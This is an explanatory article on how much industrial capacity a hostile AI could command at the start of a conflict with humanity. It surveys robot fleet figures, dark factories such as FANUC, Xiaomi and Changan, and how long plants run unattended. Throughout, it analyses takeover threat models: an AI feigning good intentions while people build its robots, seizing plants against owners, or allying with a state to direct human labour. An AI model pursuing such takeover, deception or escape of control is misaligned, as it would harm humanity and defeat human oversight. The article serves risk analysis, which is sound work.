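# How much industrial capacity an AI could command at the start of a conflict

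## What it means for an AI to command industrial capacity

Industrial capacity is the ability to make goods in quantity and to keep the machines that make them working. It matters in debates about artificial intelligence because some researchers fear that a future AI system might try to overpower humanity by force, or might intend to go on existing after humanity is gone. Either would require physical goods and upkeep. Armies use up vehicles and spare parts, and an AI needs chips, electricity to run them, and repairs to power stations, cables and cooling plant. The question is how much an AI could get made and repaired on the first day of a conflict, and how long it could keep that up.

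How much industrial capacity an AI could command at the start of a conflict depends on its *starting base*, the machines and plants it could put to productive use on the first day. Four kinds matter most. Industrial robots are programmable manipulators, usually arms fixed in place. Dark factories are plants that can run routine production without anyone on the floor. CNC machine tools cut or form metal under computer control. Humanoid robots have arms and a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels.

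### Where the question came from

In 2022 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would be at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead in the same second. This leaves open what would happen to the AI afterwards, which the forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* addresses. It interprets Yudkowsky's scenario as relying on nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic machines that copy themselves, that an AI could build within weeks, and that would do all the work people do now. Because many readers find such machines implausible, the essay assumes they are impossible and examines what else could do that work.

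In the essay's scenario, an AI relies on ordinary robots. It gains power in one country with the help of human allies, spends perhaps a year having robots build more robots, and only then turns against everyone else. The year is a guess with no calculation behind it, and the essay concedes that other countries might notice the build-up and attack it before it was complete. The conditional claim is more careful. An AI must have an industry that works without people only if it wants to run a world with no people in it. It could kill everyone and itself, or rule over living people, without any robots.

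AI Impacts, a research group, reached a similar conclusion in a post asking what winning would involve. Both sides can lose a conflict. People run the grid that powers today's AI systems and make the parts that keep the grid going. The processors last about five to seven years, and much of the skill of making new ones is in the heads of engineers scattered across the world. An AI that killed those engineers would have to rely on skills it had never tested. If it practised first, it would be easier to catch, because a machine running its own power grid is much easier to spot than a hidden motive. One reader objected that the post overlooks partial remedies because it never considers the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. That seems fair. AI systems do depend on people, but we can't tell from that alone how long an AI could get by on existing equipment and infrastructure.

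In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, listed what an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human support. The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry and could put people to work while it waited. If that is right, an AI would need an industry that runs without people only at the very end of such a plan, and the machines it could use at the beginning might include ones that people operate.

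### Machines that exist, machines an AI could control, machines that run alone

Factories hold about five million industrial robots, but that total doesn't show how many an AI could use. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) does address control, warning that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from acting for a hostile AI. But the warning is mostly about other machines. The paper's count of robots adds up mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, which can carry a load or hit something but mostly don't make anything.

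Controlling a machine doesn't guarantee that it would keep producing without people. The journalist Timothy B. Lee described the usual arrangement in industry in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A simple robot does 90% of a task, and a person sets a box of parts next to it. Even with perfect control of that robot, an AI could keep it working only until the box was empty if nobody brought more parts.

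It is also a mistake to treat the power to stop a plant as the power to run one. In August 2023, as Toyota later explained, the servers that processed its parts orders ran out of disk space during routine maintenance. The backup ran on the same system and failed in the same way. Although nobody had attacked the system, 28 assembly lines at all 14 of the company's Japanese plants stopped, according to TechRadar's *Toyota suffered a major outage after its servers ran out of storage*.

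A cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production at its British factories but did not give the attackers the ability to build cars. The company halted production on 1 September, the day after the attack, and the factories stood idle for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Experts say Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack may be costliest in UK*. They normally make about 1,000 vehicles a day. Hallam (2025), in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*, gives an estimated cost to the British economy of £1.9 billion.

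A car plant is easier to stop than to run because production depends on many conditions at once, including power, parts, orders, working machines and people in the right places. The loss of any one of these stops the plant, so an AI that wanted to run it would have to secure them all and keep them secure. Disruption can still matter in a conflict because it cuts what the other side can make. But it adds nothing to the AI's own starting industrial base, and may shrink it if the stopped plant made parts that the AI's machines use.

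### Four tests, and a welding arm

A robot that welds car or truck bodies illustrates what an AI would have to secure for one ordinary machine. Volvo Trucks' training page *Spot Welder End of Arm Tooling* describes a cell with six of these robots. A fixture holds the sheet-metal part still while each robot moves a welding gun around it. The gun pinches the sheets between two copper electrodes and passes a heavy current through them, so that the metal melts at that spot and sets as a joint. A modern plant repeats this many times. *Literal-Aware Knowledge Graph Embedding for Welding Quality Monitoring* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which uses data from the engineering company Bosch, describes lines of 10 to 20 welding machines and car bodies with up to 6,000 welds each.

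The first test is *reach*, meaning whether an AI could get commands to the machine's controller, the computer that drives it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a simulated company network in which the testers had planted no way in. Getting into a company network is not the same as reaching a welding robot, which may have no outside connection. For many machines, though, reach may not be the obstacle.

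An AI in a conflict probably has little use for truck floors, so it would have to give the machines a *new task*. *Scaling Data Science Solutions with Semantics and Machine Learning* (2023), another study of welding at Bosch, explains that each machine welds its own set of spots using programs that engineers designed in advance. An AI might well write a new program faster than the engineers could. But a fully programmable machine can still be limited to making one thing, because its fixture fits one part and its gun reaches only certain seams. Welding something else takes a different fixture, a heavy piece of steel that somebody has to make, carry in and bolt down.

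*Feeding* means keeping the machine supplied. Pressed sheets have to arrive in the right order and the right way round, and finished bodies have to leave. The gun also needs electricity and a steady flow of chilled water to keep its tips from overheating. Each of these depends on another machine, and the same questions apply to that machine.

Factories also need *repair*. The copper tips on a welding gun wear with every few welds, so the Volvo robots stop after a programmed number and take the gun to a device that recuts them. *Keeping electrodes in tip-top shape*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, reports frequent stoppages at plants that maintain the tips poorly, especially when welding aluminium. Plants can also automate replacing worn tips, or caps. SVS's *Electrode Cap Changer* pulls them off the gun and fits new ones from a magazine of five or ten. Someone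 still has to refill the magazine and replace split hoses, worn cables and burnt-out motors.

A machine counts as productive for long only if the AI can reach it, set it to a new task, keep it supplied, and keep it in repair. Reaching the machine and much of the work of setting it to a new task depend on information, and an AI may be very good at both. Supply and repair mostly require manual work.

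### How long a plant runs after the last person leaves

Feeding and repair rarely fail immediately, so a yes or no is too crude a measure for them. A more useful measure is *unattended endurance*, which is how long a machine or plant keeps producing after the last person leaves. Dividing the stock of each thing the machine uses up by its rate of use gives an estimate of how long that stock will last, and the shortest of these times is the upper limit on endurance.

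Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the welding arm makes one weld every ten seconds and a pair of caps lasts 5,000 welds, or about 14 hours. Ten spare caps make five more pairs, so together with the pair already on the gun, the caps last about three and a half days. But if the racks beside the line hold only eight hours' worth of pressed sheets, the arm stops after eight hours and the spare caps make no difference. Doubling the stock of sheets would keep the arm running for another eight hours.

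Breakdowns lower the figure further, and they affect a production line more than a single machine. Suppose each machine has a 98% chance of getting through a shift without a fault that needs a person. A line of 15 such machines, where any one fault stops the rest, would run unattended through one shift about 74% of the time, and through a full day of three shifts about 40% of the time.

### Self-sufficient AI, and the milestones on the way

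At the far end of the scale, endurance has no limit, a condition Cotra (2026) named in *Self-sufficient AI*. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry, such that the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every person died. AI must be capable of this work and machines must have actually taken it over, so an AI that could run every power station is not self-sufficient while people still run them. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when the condition might hold. Cotra also grants that an AI could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work, which fits the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer.

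Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposes three milestones for single sectors of the economy. They can be distinguished by two quantities: *h*, the share of a sector's output that would be lost if all the people left, and *m*, the share that would be lost if the AI systems and their machines were removed.

- *Adequacy* is the first point at which *h* falls below 100%. Machines alone can produce something, however little.
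- *Parity* is the first point at which *m* exceeds *h*. Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy* is the first point at which *h* drops below zero. Output would rise if the people left, as happens in chess, where a human partner is dead weight to a computer.

The two shares can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines work together. Farming would lose well over 90% of its yield without modern machinery, by Cotra's estimate, and all of it without people. A sector can therefore pass parity and still need people. If *m* is 90% and *h* is 60%, the sector has passed parity but would still lose 60% of its output without its workforce.

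Cotra claims that *h* is 100% in every major sector and always has been. If everyone who farms were gone, the tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. She argues from this example and from general history, without measurements, but exceptions are hard to find when considering a whole sector over a long enough time. Solar panels, for instance, make power with nobody near them, but only until the grid develops a fault that nobody is there to repair.

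The claim allows for output to continue for a while after people leave. A tractor that needs a driver stops when the driver leaves, but a welding line can keep running while it has sheets in its racks and a program in its controllers. Cotra similarly expects that progress in AI research would grind to a halt "within weeks" if AI agents had to do it alone. Her 100% figure describes the eventual state of output, and unattended endurance is the time it takes to reach that state. An AI at the start of a conflict could use whatever was produced in the meantime.

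### Who is on the AI's side

All of this assumes that people leave. In most conflicts they would be present, and what they did would depend on how the AI came to be in charge.

The AI may already run plants with the owners' permission, scheduling the work, programming the robots and ordering the parts. That role gives it access to the plants' machines, which workers keep feeding and repairing because, as far as they know, they are working for their employer. *One does not simply replace the humans*, another forum essay, argues that a hostile AI could feign good intentions and let people build its robots, but that this would take a long time because it would need everything from silicon mining to final assembly. Once people discover the AI's hostility, the owners will withdraw their permission and the workers may leave.

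An AI that seizes control against its owners' will starts with much less capacity, because the owners can switch things off. CIR Magazine's *Cyber attack halts production at Jaguar Land Rover* reports that the company shut down its own computer systems to contain the attack, which was part of how its stoppage began. Owners can usually idle a plant to keep a hostile AI from using it, though they lose the output too. The AI keeps only the machines that its opponents cannot switch off or reach in person, and only for as long as those machines run unattended.

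An AI starts with the most industrial capacity if a company or a state sides with it. Workers stay on, under orders or for wages, guards keep opponents from shutting down the machines, and suppliers keep delivering. People can load and repair the machines on the AI's instructions, an arrangement known as AI-directed labour. The forum scenario that begins with a single country is an example. Such an AI is limited by how much of the industry it needs lies within its ally's borders. A large country may have nearly all the industry needed for sheet metal and engines, but the supply chain for advanced chips runs through a few firms in many countries. AI Impacts judges that winning over everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group.

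## The five million industrial robots now in factories

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, gathers sales records from nearly all makers of industrial robots and publishes the results each year as *World Robotics*. The 2026 edition puts the number of robots in use at the end of 2025 at a record 5 million (IFR, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). That is 9% more than a year earlier and more than twice the number seven years earlier. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that factories installed 603,000 robots during 2025, up from 254,000 in 2015. Factories in China installed 354,000 of the 2025 total, or 59%.

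### Where the robots are and what they do

If a state sided with an AI, the AI would start with the robots on that state's territory, so their uneven distribution matters. Five countries have about three quarters of the world's industrial robots. In the table below, each country's share of the world's robots comes from IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and its ratio of robots to workers comes from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

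| Country | Share of the world's robots, end of 2024 | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 43.5% | 354,000 | 193 |
| Japan | 9.7% | 36,200 | 452 |
| United States | 8.4% | 38,500 | 323 |
| South Korea | 8.4% | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | 6.0% | under 25,000 | 469 |

China had 2,027,190 industrial robots at the end of 2024 (Müller, 2025, *World Robotics 2025*). Adding the 2025 installations and subtracting the oldest machines gives about 2.3 million at the end of 2025. The United States had roughly 390,000 at the end of 2024, about a fifth of China's total. The Chinese figures may be somewhat too high. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese firms can gain subsidies by exaggerating their robot purchases and that young robot makers have reasons to overstate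 their sales, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

The electronics and car industries buy about half of all new robots. From 2022 to 2024, electronics makers bought 25% and the car industry 24%, according to Müller's yearly figures. Metal and machinery firms bought 14%, plastics and chemicals firms 4%, and food firms 3%. The customer's industry was not recorded for 16%. Robots bought in those three years make up about a third of the fleet, so these shares are a fair guide to the whole. Grant-Chapman and colleagues attribute the concentration to the conditions robots need to recoup their cost: repetitive work in predictable surroundings, large production runs, a demand for precision, and an owner with capital to spend.

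An AI that needed vehicles, machines and spare parts would probably find the robots in metal and machinery plants more useful than those in electronics plants, because many electronics robots are small and handle light parts. Metal and machinery firms in China installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44% more than the year before and almost as many as the car industry there, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

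Industrial robots are most often used for handling, which covers loading and unloading other machines, stacking pallets and packing. Welding and assembly are much less common, and most robots don't shape or join anything. The Express Tribune's *Industrial robots working in factories surpass 5M worldwide* (2026) gives figures, apparently for new robots in Türkiye, of 59% for handling and machine tending and 16% for welding and soldering. A handling robot produces nothing without the machine it serves, so an AI that took over an arm beside a moulding press would also need to control the press to get any output.

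### How the federation arrives at five million

The worldwide operational stock of factory robots is an estimate. For Japan, the national robot association supplies its own total. For every other country, Müller explains, the federation adds up the installations of the past 12 years, assuming that each robot works for 12 years and then immediately leaves service.

The 2025 edition keeps the assumption that robots last 12 years "until further notice", and the 2026 edition appears to keep it too. Regional installations from 2014 to 2024 add up to about 4.45 million, and the 603,000 robots installed in 2025 bring the total to 5.06 million, close to the published 5 million. An 11-year life would give 4.8 million and a 13-year life nearly 5.3 million.

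The federation last examined its assumption that robots last 12 years in 2000, when a pilot study with large robot makers suggested that the average might be closer to 15. But Müller expects the cheap robots that have become popular in recent years to last less than five years. If the true average were ten years, about 4.6 million robots would be in use. More than half of the robots in the count entered it in 2021 or later, so a mistake about how long old robots last affects only part of the total.

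The count also includes some robots that make nothing yet. Many suppliers report shipments instead of installations, so a robot still in a warehouse or an engineering firm's workshop may already be counted. A few of the counted arms serve drinks or assist in surgery.

The federation's count of five million excludes much automatic machinery, including loading devices built into machine tools, the machines that place components on circuit boards, and automated storage systems. It also excludes manipulators that a person steers remotely. The federation counts wheeled mobile robots separately, as service robots, but if one carries an arm, the arm is counted as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. Storage systems and mobile robots bring parts to the arms, so they directly affect whether a factory can run without people. The count is therefore a poor measure of how automated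 the plants are.

### Putting an arm to work

The arm is the cheap part of a working robot installation. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of new robots at a record $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024. That price covers a jointed arm and a controller, but no tool for the end of the wrist.

Specialist firms called system integrators usually do the rest. They choose or design a tool for the wrist, such as a gripper, a set of suction cups or a welding gun. They also build the fixture or tray for the workpieces, which has to be exact because most arms repeat stored movements and will miss a part that is a few centimetres off.

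The robot then needs a program. Traditionally, an engineer uses a handheld control to steer the arm to each point and store the position, and the controller works out the path between points. The program also needs signals from the surrounding equipment, so that the gripper closes only once a sensor has detected a part and the arm enters a press only when the press is open. For complicated cells, engineers write the program in a simulation first, then correct it on the factory floor because the real fixture is never exactly where the drawing shows it.

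A fast-moving robot arm can kill someone, so most industrial robots work inside a fence. Opening the gate stops the arm, and restarting it typically requires a person to check that the cell is empty and press a button outside. An AI with full control of the robot's program may therefore still need a person to restart the arm after the gate has been opened. Smaller "collaborative" robots can work without a fence if they move slowly and gently enough.

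By a common rule of thumb, a finished installation costs about three times as much as the bare arm, so an installation with an average-priced arm would cost around $90,000. Most of the extra money buys equipment and skilled labour for one job. According to Müller, the integrators who set up these installations are often the bottleneck in the spread of robots, especially among small firms.

Some of this work is getting easier. Buyers can now guide certain robots through a simple task by hand, or download a ready-made program, without hiring an integrator. IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), which the robot maker FANUC sponsored, describes AI tools that automate programming and simplify integration. FANUC has a commercial interest in this prediction, but it is plausible because much of an integrator's work is design and code. An AI good at both could remove most of the engineering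 delay, though people or machines would still have to build the gripper and bolt down the fence.

### Why a new product needs new tooling

The federation's definition of an industrial robot shows the limit of reprogramming. The robot must be *reprogrammable*, meaning its owner can change its movements without physically altering it, and *multipurpose*, meaning the owner can adapt it to a different application by physically altering it.

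An AI might, for example, try to switch a robot arm from lifting plastic car bumpers out of a moulding machine to loading steel blanks into a lathe that cuts gears. Writing the new movements might take the AI minutes. But the arm's suction cups hold rough, oily steel badly, so it needs a gripper with jaws, and the blanks have to arrive in trays that hold them at known positions. The blanks may also be heavier than the arm can lift, which reprogramming can't fix. If the lathe is in another building, a crew has to unbolt the arm, move it, anchor it, wire it up and fence it in.

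A competent workshop could do each of these jobs without difficulty and could probably finish the whole conversion within a few weeks. Converting many arms is harder because they work in very different cells, and each conversion needs its own drawings, metal parts and fitters. Making the metal parts takes machine tools, which need their own tooling.

Tool changers and cameras reduce the problem. A tool changer lets an arm put down one gripper and pick up another, so a cell with a well-stocked rack can switch between jobs without human help. Cameras help an arm find loose parts in a bin, which reduces the need for trays. Even with these devices, an AI is limited to the tools somebody has already made and the loads the arm can carry.

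The easiest option for an AI is to keep production lines making what they already make. Trucks, batteries, electric motors and circuit boards are all useful in a war, and a plant that already makes them needs no new tooling. But the AI still has to keep the whole plant and its suppliers running.

### Five million robots and 330 million workers

The federation measures *robot density*, the number of robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. The world average for 2025 was 152, or one robot for every 66 workers. At that ratio, 5 million robots imply a manufacturing workforce of about 330 million.

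An older, higher average from the 2025 edition, 177 for 2024, still circulates. It implied one robot for every 56 workers and a workforce of about 260 million. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* reports that the federation later cut the average to 132, after China's statistics bureau issued new employment data. The number of robots hadn't changed, so the revision added some 90 million workers to the implied total. In Demaitre's *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (2026), Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomes the correction because the new data seem better. But Müller cautions that employment data arrive late and are often estimates, so 330 million is a rough figure at best.

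Even in South Korea, which has by far the most robots per worker, manufacturing workers outnumber robots about nine to one. The European Union averages 240 robots per 10,000 workers, and Sweden, which ranks fifth worldwide, has 392, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The number of robots per worker also varies widely between industries within a country. In Türkiye, the car industry has 374 robots per 10,000 workers and the rest of manufacturing has 35, The Express Tribune reports.

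A rough way to compare robots with workers is to count each robot as three people, because it can run through three shifts a day. The five million robots would then equal 15 million workers, or under 5% of the workforce. Counting each robot as six people, to allow for its speed, would raise the share to 9%.

Such sums give a sense of scale, but they treat arms and people as interchangeable. A welding arm may well outdo several human welders on the seams it is set up to weld. But it can't clear a jam at the next station, unload a lorry or notice a leaking hose, all of which a worker may do in one morning. Most arms would also soon stop without people. People could still make most of what factories make without any arms, though more slowly and often less well.

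### The fleet at the end of 2029

Most debate about AI takeover concerns the coming years, so the size of the future fleet also matters. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations grow at a steady rate between those years, there will be about 702,000 in 2027 and 752,000 in 2028, for a four-year total of about 2.92 million.

Under the 12-year assumption, every robot from 2014 to 2017 leaves the count in that time. Müller's regional figures for those years add up to 213,000, 249,000, 297,000 and 393,000, or 1.15 million in all. (The true total is slightly higher, because the regional figures omit some robots. For 2015 they fall about 5,000 short of the world total.) The stock at the end of 2029 is then

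5.0 million − 1.15 million + 2.92 million ≈ 6.8 million.

That is about a third more than at the end of 2025. If the workforce stayed the same size, there would be one robot for every 49 workers.

The forecast is a fairly small source of error. A year earlier the federation had expected 575,000 installations in 2025, and the actual number was 5% higher. Samantha Mou of the research firm Interact Analysis, also quoted by Demaitre, expects shipments to grow by 6.7% a year until 2030, and applying that rate to the federation's count gives a fleet of 6.7 million. Service life matters much more. The fleet reaches about 7.7 million if robots last 15 years, because those from 2015 to 2017 are still at work, but only 6 million if they last ten.

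### The four tests applied to the fleet

Nobody knows how many of these robots an AI could reach. *World Robotics* sorts robots by type, country, industry and application, but doesn't record which ones have a network connection or a remote service contract. Many robots exchange signals with other machines on their production line, but that doesn't make them reachable from outside the plant. If a tenth of the robots were reachable from outside, an AI could send commands to 500,000 of them. If half were, it could send commands to 2.5 million. The uncertainty matters most for an AI acting against the owners' will, because an AI acting with their consent could use the connections they provide.

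An AI could easily give a robot a new task that resembles its old one, such as a different weld pattern on the same part. For less similar tasks, each robot cell would need to be physically converted, and almost none of that work would be done on the first day of a conflict. At first, therefore, these robots would make almost entirely the goods that their plants were already making.

Most arms would fail first at *feeding*, because nearly all are fixed in place and can at most pass parts between neighbouring machines. A small minority of plants are built around robots and automate more of this work.

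A lack of *repair* would limit the robots more slowly, at least through wear. About 4% of the fleet reaches the end of its assumed life in 2026. Even if factories installed no more robots, some 3.9 million of today's 5 million would still be under 12 years old at the end of 2029. But robots last that long because technicians maintain them. Many arms, for example, rely on small batteries to preserve their position readings while the power is off. If the batteries run flat during a power cut, somebody has to replace them and recalibrate the arm before it can work again.

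## Factories that run with no workers on the production floor

Most robot arms rely on people to bring them material and take away what they make. In a dark factory, driverless carts, conveyors or automated warehouses do this instead, so the lights could stay off. Technicians may still come in when something breaks, engineers may work in a control room, and people may unload lorries at the gate. Companies also use the name loosely for plants that have few workers on the floor rather than none.

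An AI's starting base depends on how long plants can run unattended, without even technicians or engineers. Companies rarely publish this. One of the few definite figures comes from MTU, a German maker of aircraft engines. *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, reports that MTU's automated line for airfoils, the blades inside an engine, can run by itself for up to 66 hours.

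### Robots that build robots

The Japanese company FANUC makes industrial robots, machine tools and the computers that control them. At its complex in Oshino, near Mount Fuji, robots assemble other robots. Jonathan Tilley of the consultancy McKinsey reported that only four workers per shift supervised one plant there. An account of an open day, published by GE, describes rows of machines with nobody tending them and a lone worker who appeared with what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment.

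The head of FANUC's European business described a similar setup in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021). FANUC then had more than 4,000 robots in its own factories, and some plants ran with a handful of people. Most of the staff were engineers who worked away from the production floor and got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong.

The degree of automation varies by product. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots do everything from mounting circuit boards to testing in the plants that make servo amplifiers, which power a robot's motors. The machining plants, which cut metal parts, can run unmanned at night and over weekends. But people work beside collaborative robots to assemble the heavy parts of FANUC's moulding machines and the spindles of its small machining centres.

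A weekend is about 60 hours, close to MTU's figure. Articles about FANUC often mention a much longer run of 30 days. That claim goes back to a 2003 article in Business 2.0 magazine, which reported that the company's robots could build other robots unsupervised for that long. There seems to be no public record of such a run, and the claim fits poorly with having four supervisors on every shift.

The factory that makes metal cabinets for FANUC's robot controllers shows how slowly the last few jobs are automated. It opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation, with robots cutting, bending, welding and painting the sheet metal. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* recounts that small stoppages kept interrupting production. For a second building in 2011, engineers changed the layout, added buffer stocks between machines and gave the robots cameras. A third followed in 2016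 with more automatic inspection. In 2022 the company reopened the first building with machines that clean the bending dies and wireless devices to replace cables that kept causing trouble. FANUC said it wanted the renewed factory to run for long hours "with minimal staff". Other manufacturers probably have further to go, since FANUC makes the robots itself and still plans for some staff after more than two decades of work on what is basically a metal box.

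### Phones from Changping

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a plant in Beijing's Changping district in 2024 to make its more expensive phones. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) describes the process from start to finish. Machines place components on circuit boards, and robot arms carry up to 40 boards at a time to testing equipment. Another robot adds cushioning and steel plates. Robots then build the boards into phones, fit the back covers, and send the phones on for water resistance, camera and sound tests.

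At Xiaomi's dark factory, people load components into the placement machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. They also handle supervision and maintenance, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*.

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, wrote that "100% of the key processes are automated" at the plant (New Atlas, 2024). *ONE SMARTPHONE EVERY SIX SECONDS* (Chiang, 2025) reports that the company gave an automation rate of 81% during a press visit. Both figures may be true if loading and packing don't count as key processes. An AI trying to run the plant alone would have to handle those tasks too, since the placement machines stop when they run out of components.

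How soon that would happen can be roughly estimated. Xiaomi gives the plant's capacity as 10 million phones a year on 11 lines, or about 104 phones an hour on each. Suppose, as an invented but plausible case, that each phone uses 100 of one common capacitor and that a reel holds 10,000. The reel lasts just under an hour. Ten reels loaded in advance would keep the line going overnight, but not for a second night. (Xiaomi's output figures are themselves shaky. One phone every six seconds makes 5.3 million a year, and reaching 10 million takes one every 3.2 seconds.)

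Xiaomi doesn't appear to have published a record of any unattended run. The figures for the plant's speed, capacity and automation rate come only from the company, though reporters have seen the lines working.

### A car plant that could "theoretically" go dark

The carmaker Changan opened a plant in Chongqing in 2024 and called it Asia's largest dark factory. It has more than 2,000 robots and driverless vehicles and finishes a car every 60 seconds. CQNews, a Chongqing news service, lists over 1,400 robots, 650 guided carts and 200 fully automated workstations, and repeats the claim that the key processes are 100% automated. Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that the plant can "theoretically" operate without any human labour, but nobody seems to have documented a shift there without workers.

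The plant's official capacity suggests that Changan runs it for about the same hours as an ordinary car plant with a full workforce. The Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *重庆市建设项目环境影响评价文件批准书* (2026), an approval for changes at the plant, puts its capacity at 280,000 cars a year. At one car a minute, that takes about 4,700 hours, or two eight-hour shifts on some 290 days.

On one Changan line in Chongqing, 140 robots work with 60 people, and a similar line used to need about 200 people. *Chang'an boosts Chongqing's industrial growth with tech* (Li, Tan and Liu, 2025) reports these figures but doesn't identify the plant. A worker there said that people had repeatedly adjusted the robots' paths to match what happened on the line, which took a lot of skill and time. Demand for people who can maintain robots was rising.

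Changan's deputy chief engineer, Tan Yingcong, is more cautious than the company's publicity. *From Point AI to Factory-Level Intelligence, Bridging Four Gaps is Key* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that at an industry conference in July 2026, Tan named four gaps between today's plants and ones that could run themselves. Data sit in systems that aren't connected. Much of the know-how is on paper or in veteran workers' heads. People rarely use the results of AI analysis in their decisions, and once an AI has made a decision, it is often unclear which machine could carry it out. Changan profits from a reputation for automation, so Tan's admission is better evidence than its publicity.

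### Machine tools, iron ore and steel

Shenyang Machine Tool, a Chinese state-owned company, has converted three workshops into dark factories. Reporters from China's state news agency visited one at ten in the evening and saw almost nobody, according to Wu and Hong's *探访“黑灯工厂”* (2026). Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten gantry machining centres, large machine tools that span the part they cut like a bridge. Robot arms picked up the workpieces and clamped them in place. Previously, each worker looked after at most two machines and loaded them by hand.

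A manager at the company says production efficiency has risen by 50%. The workshop can run around the clock, but the company gives no headcount and doesn't say how long the workshop has run unattended. The company has installed an AI system that raises an alarm when it detects flames or someone smoking, so people evidently still come in.

The same journalists visited an iron-ore plant at Guanbaoshan, owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Two large ball mills, rotating drums in which steel balls crush the ore, turn with nobody beside them. One kind of robot patrols to inspect the equipment and another cleans up. The operators sit in a control centre two kilometres away and run the whole process from there, from raw ore to finished product. Ore processing suits this arrangement because the material arrives in bulk, flows through the same equipment all year, and doesn't have to be positioned exactly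 for a gripper. But the balls shrink and the drum's lining wears thin, and replacing a lining normally takes a crew with lifting gear. Wu and Hong don't say how long the mills can run without a visit.

Control room operators at a Baosteel steelworks in Shanghai now intervene every 30 minutes instead of every three, or 48 times a day instead of 480, according to a deputy director who spoke to Chinese state media. eWeek's *China Bets on AI and Robots to Protect Its Factory Edge* (2025) repeats the figure.

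The works might keep running for more than half an hour after its people left, because many of these interventions are probably small corrections to a temperature or a speed, made from a desk, which an AI in control of the works could make itself. Others may need someone to walk over and free a jammed strip of steel. An AI's ability to run the works alone depends largely on what share of the interventions need physical work, which Baosteel hasn't published.

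### Two factories that automated too much

In 1985 Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, was building a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, that was meant to run with machines and no people and help the company catch up with its Japanese competitors. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026) calls the result shambolic. Robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, costs ran far over budget, and GM eventually closed the plant. The Saginaw plant made axles, so some of these details may belong to GM's car-assembly plant at Hamtramck in Detroit, which had similar trouble in the same years. At either plant, the robots repeated stored movements and had little ability to detect a wrong part. Cheap cameras and better software have since solved much of that problem.

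Tesla's failure in 2018 had different causes. The company was trying to build 5,000 of its new Model 3 cars a week in Fremont, California, and had automated final assembly and the supply of parts far more heavily than other carmakers. The complex conveyor network that carried parts to the line kept failing, so Tesla tore it out. One robot could not reliably pick up the fluffy fibreglass mats it was meant to lay on top of battery packs. Tesla later tested cars without the mats and found no need for them. Chief executive Elon Musk conceded in April that the excessive automation had been a mistake. Tesla put people back on the line, set up a simpler second line in a large tent, and reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June.

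Robots would still have trouble handling fluffy mats today. Roland Berger names assembly as the bottleneck for unmanned production, because products vary and because cables, tubes and packaging bend when a robot grips them. Cars contain many such parts, which helps explain why the convincing examples of dark factories cut metal, mould plastic or mount components on boards, while the car plants still have workers.

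### What China's smart-factory grades measure

China's government awards "smart factory" status in four grades. Wu and Hong give the totals in their article on dark factories, so a reader could easily mistake them for a count of unmanned plants.

| Grade | Factories, September 2026 | Who decides | Share of scenarios that must use AI (2025 criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | over 56,000 | the firm itself | none set |
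| Advanced | over 9,000 | provincial authorities or central state-owned groups | none set |
| Excellent | over 500 | national ministries, after expert review and spot checks | 20% |
| Leading | 15 | national ministries, after expert review, spot checks and an oral defence | 60% |

The rules on who decides a factory's grade come from two official notices. China's industry ministry (MIIT) issued *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025) with five other government bodies. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued *关于开展2026年度卓越级智能工厂、领航级智能工厂申报工作的通知* (2026), which covers the top two grades.

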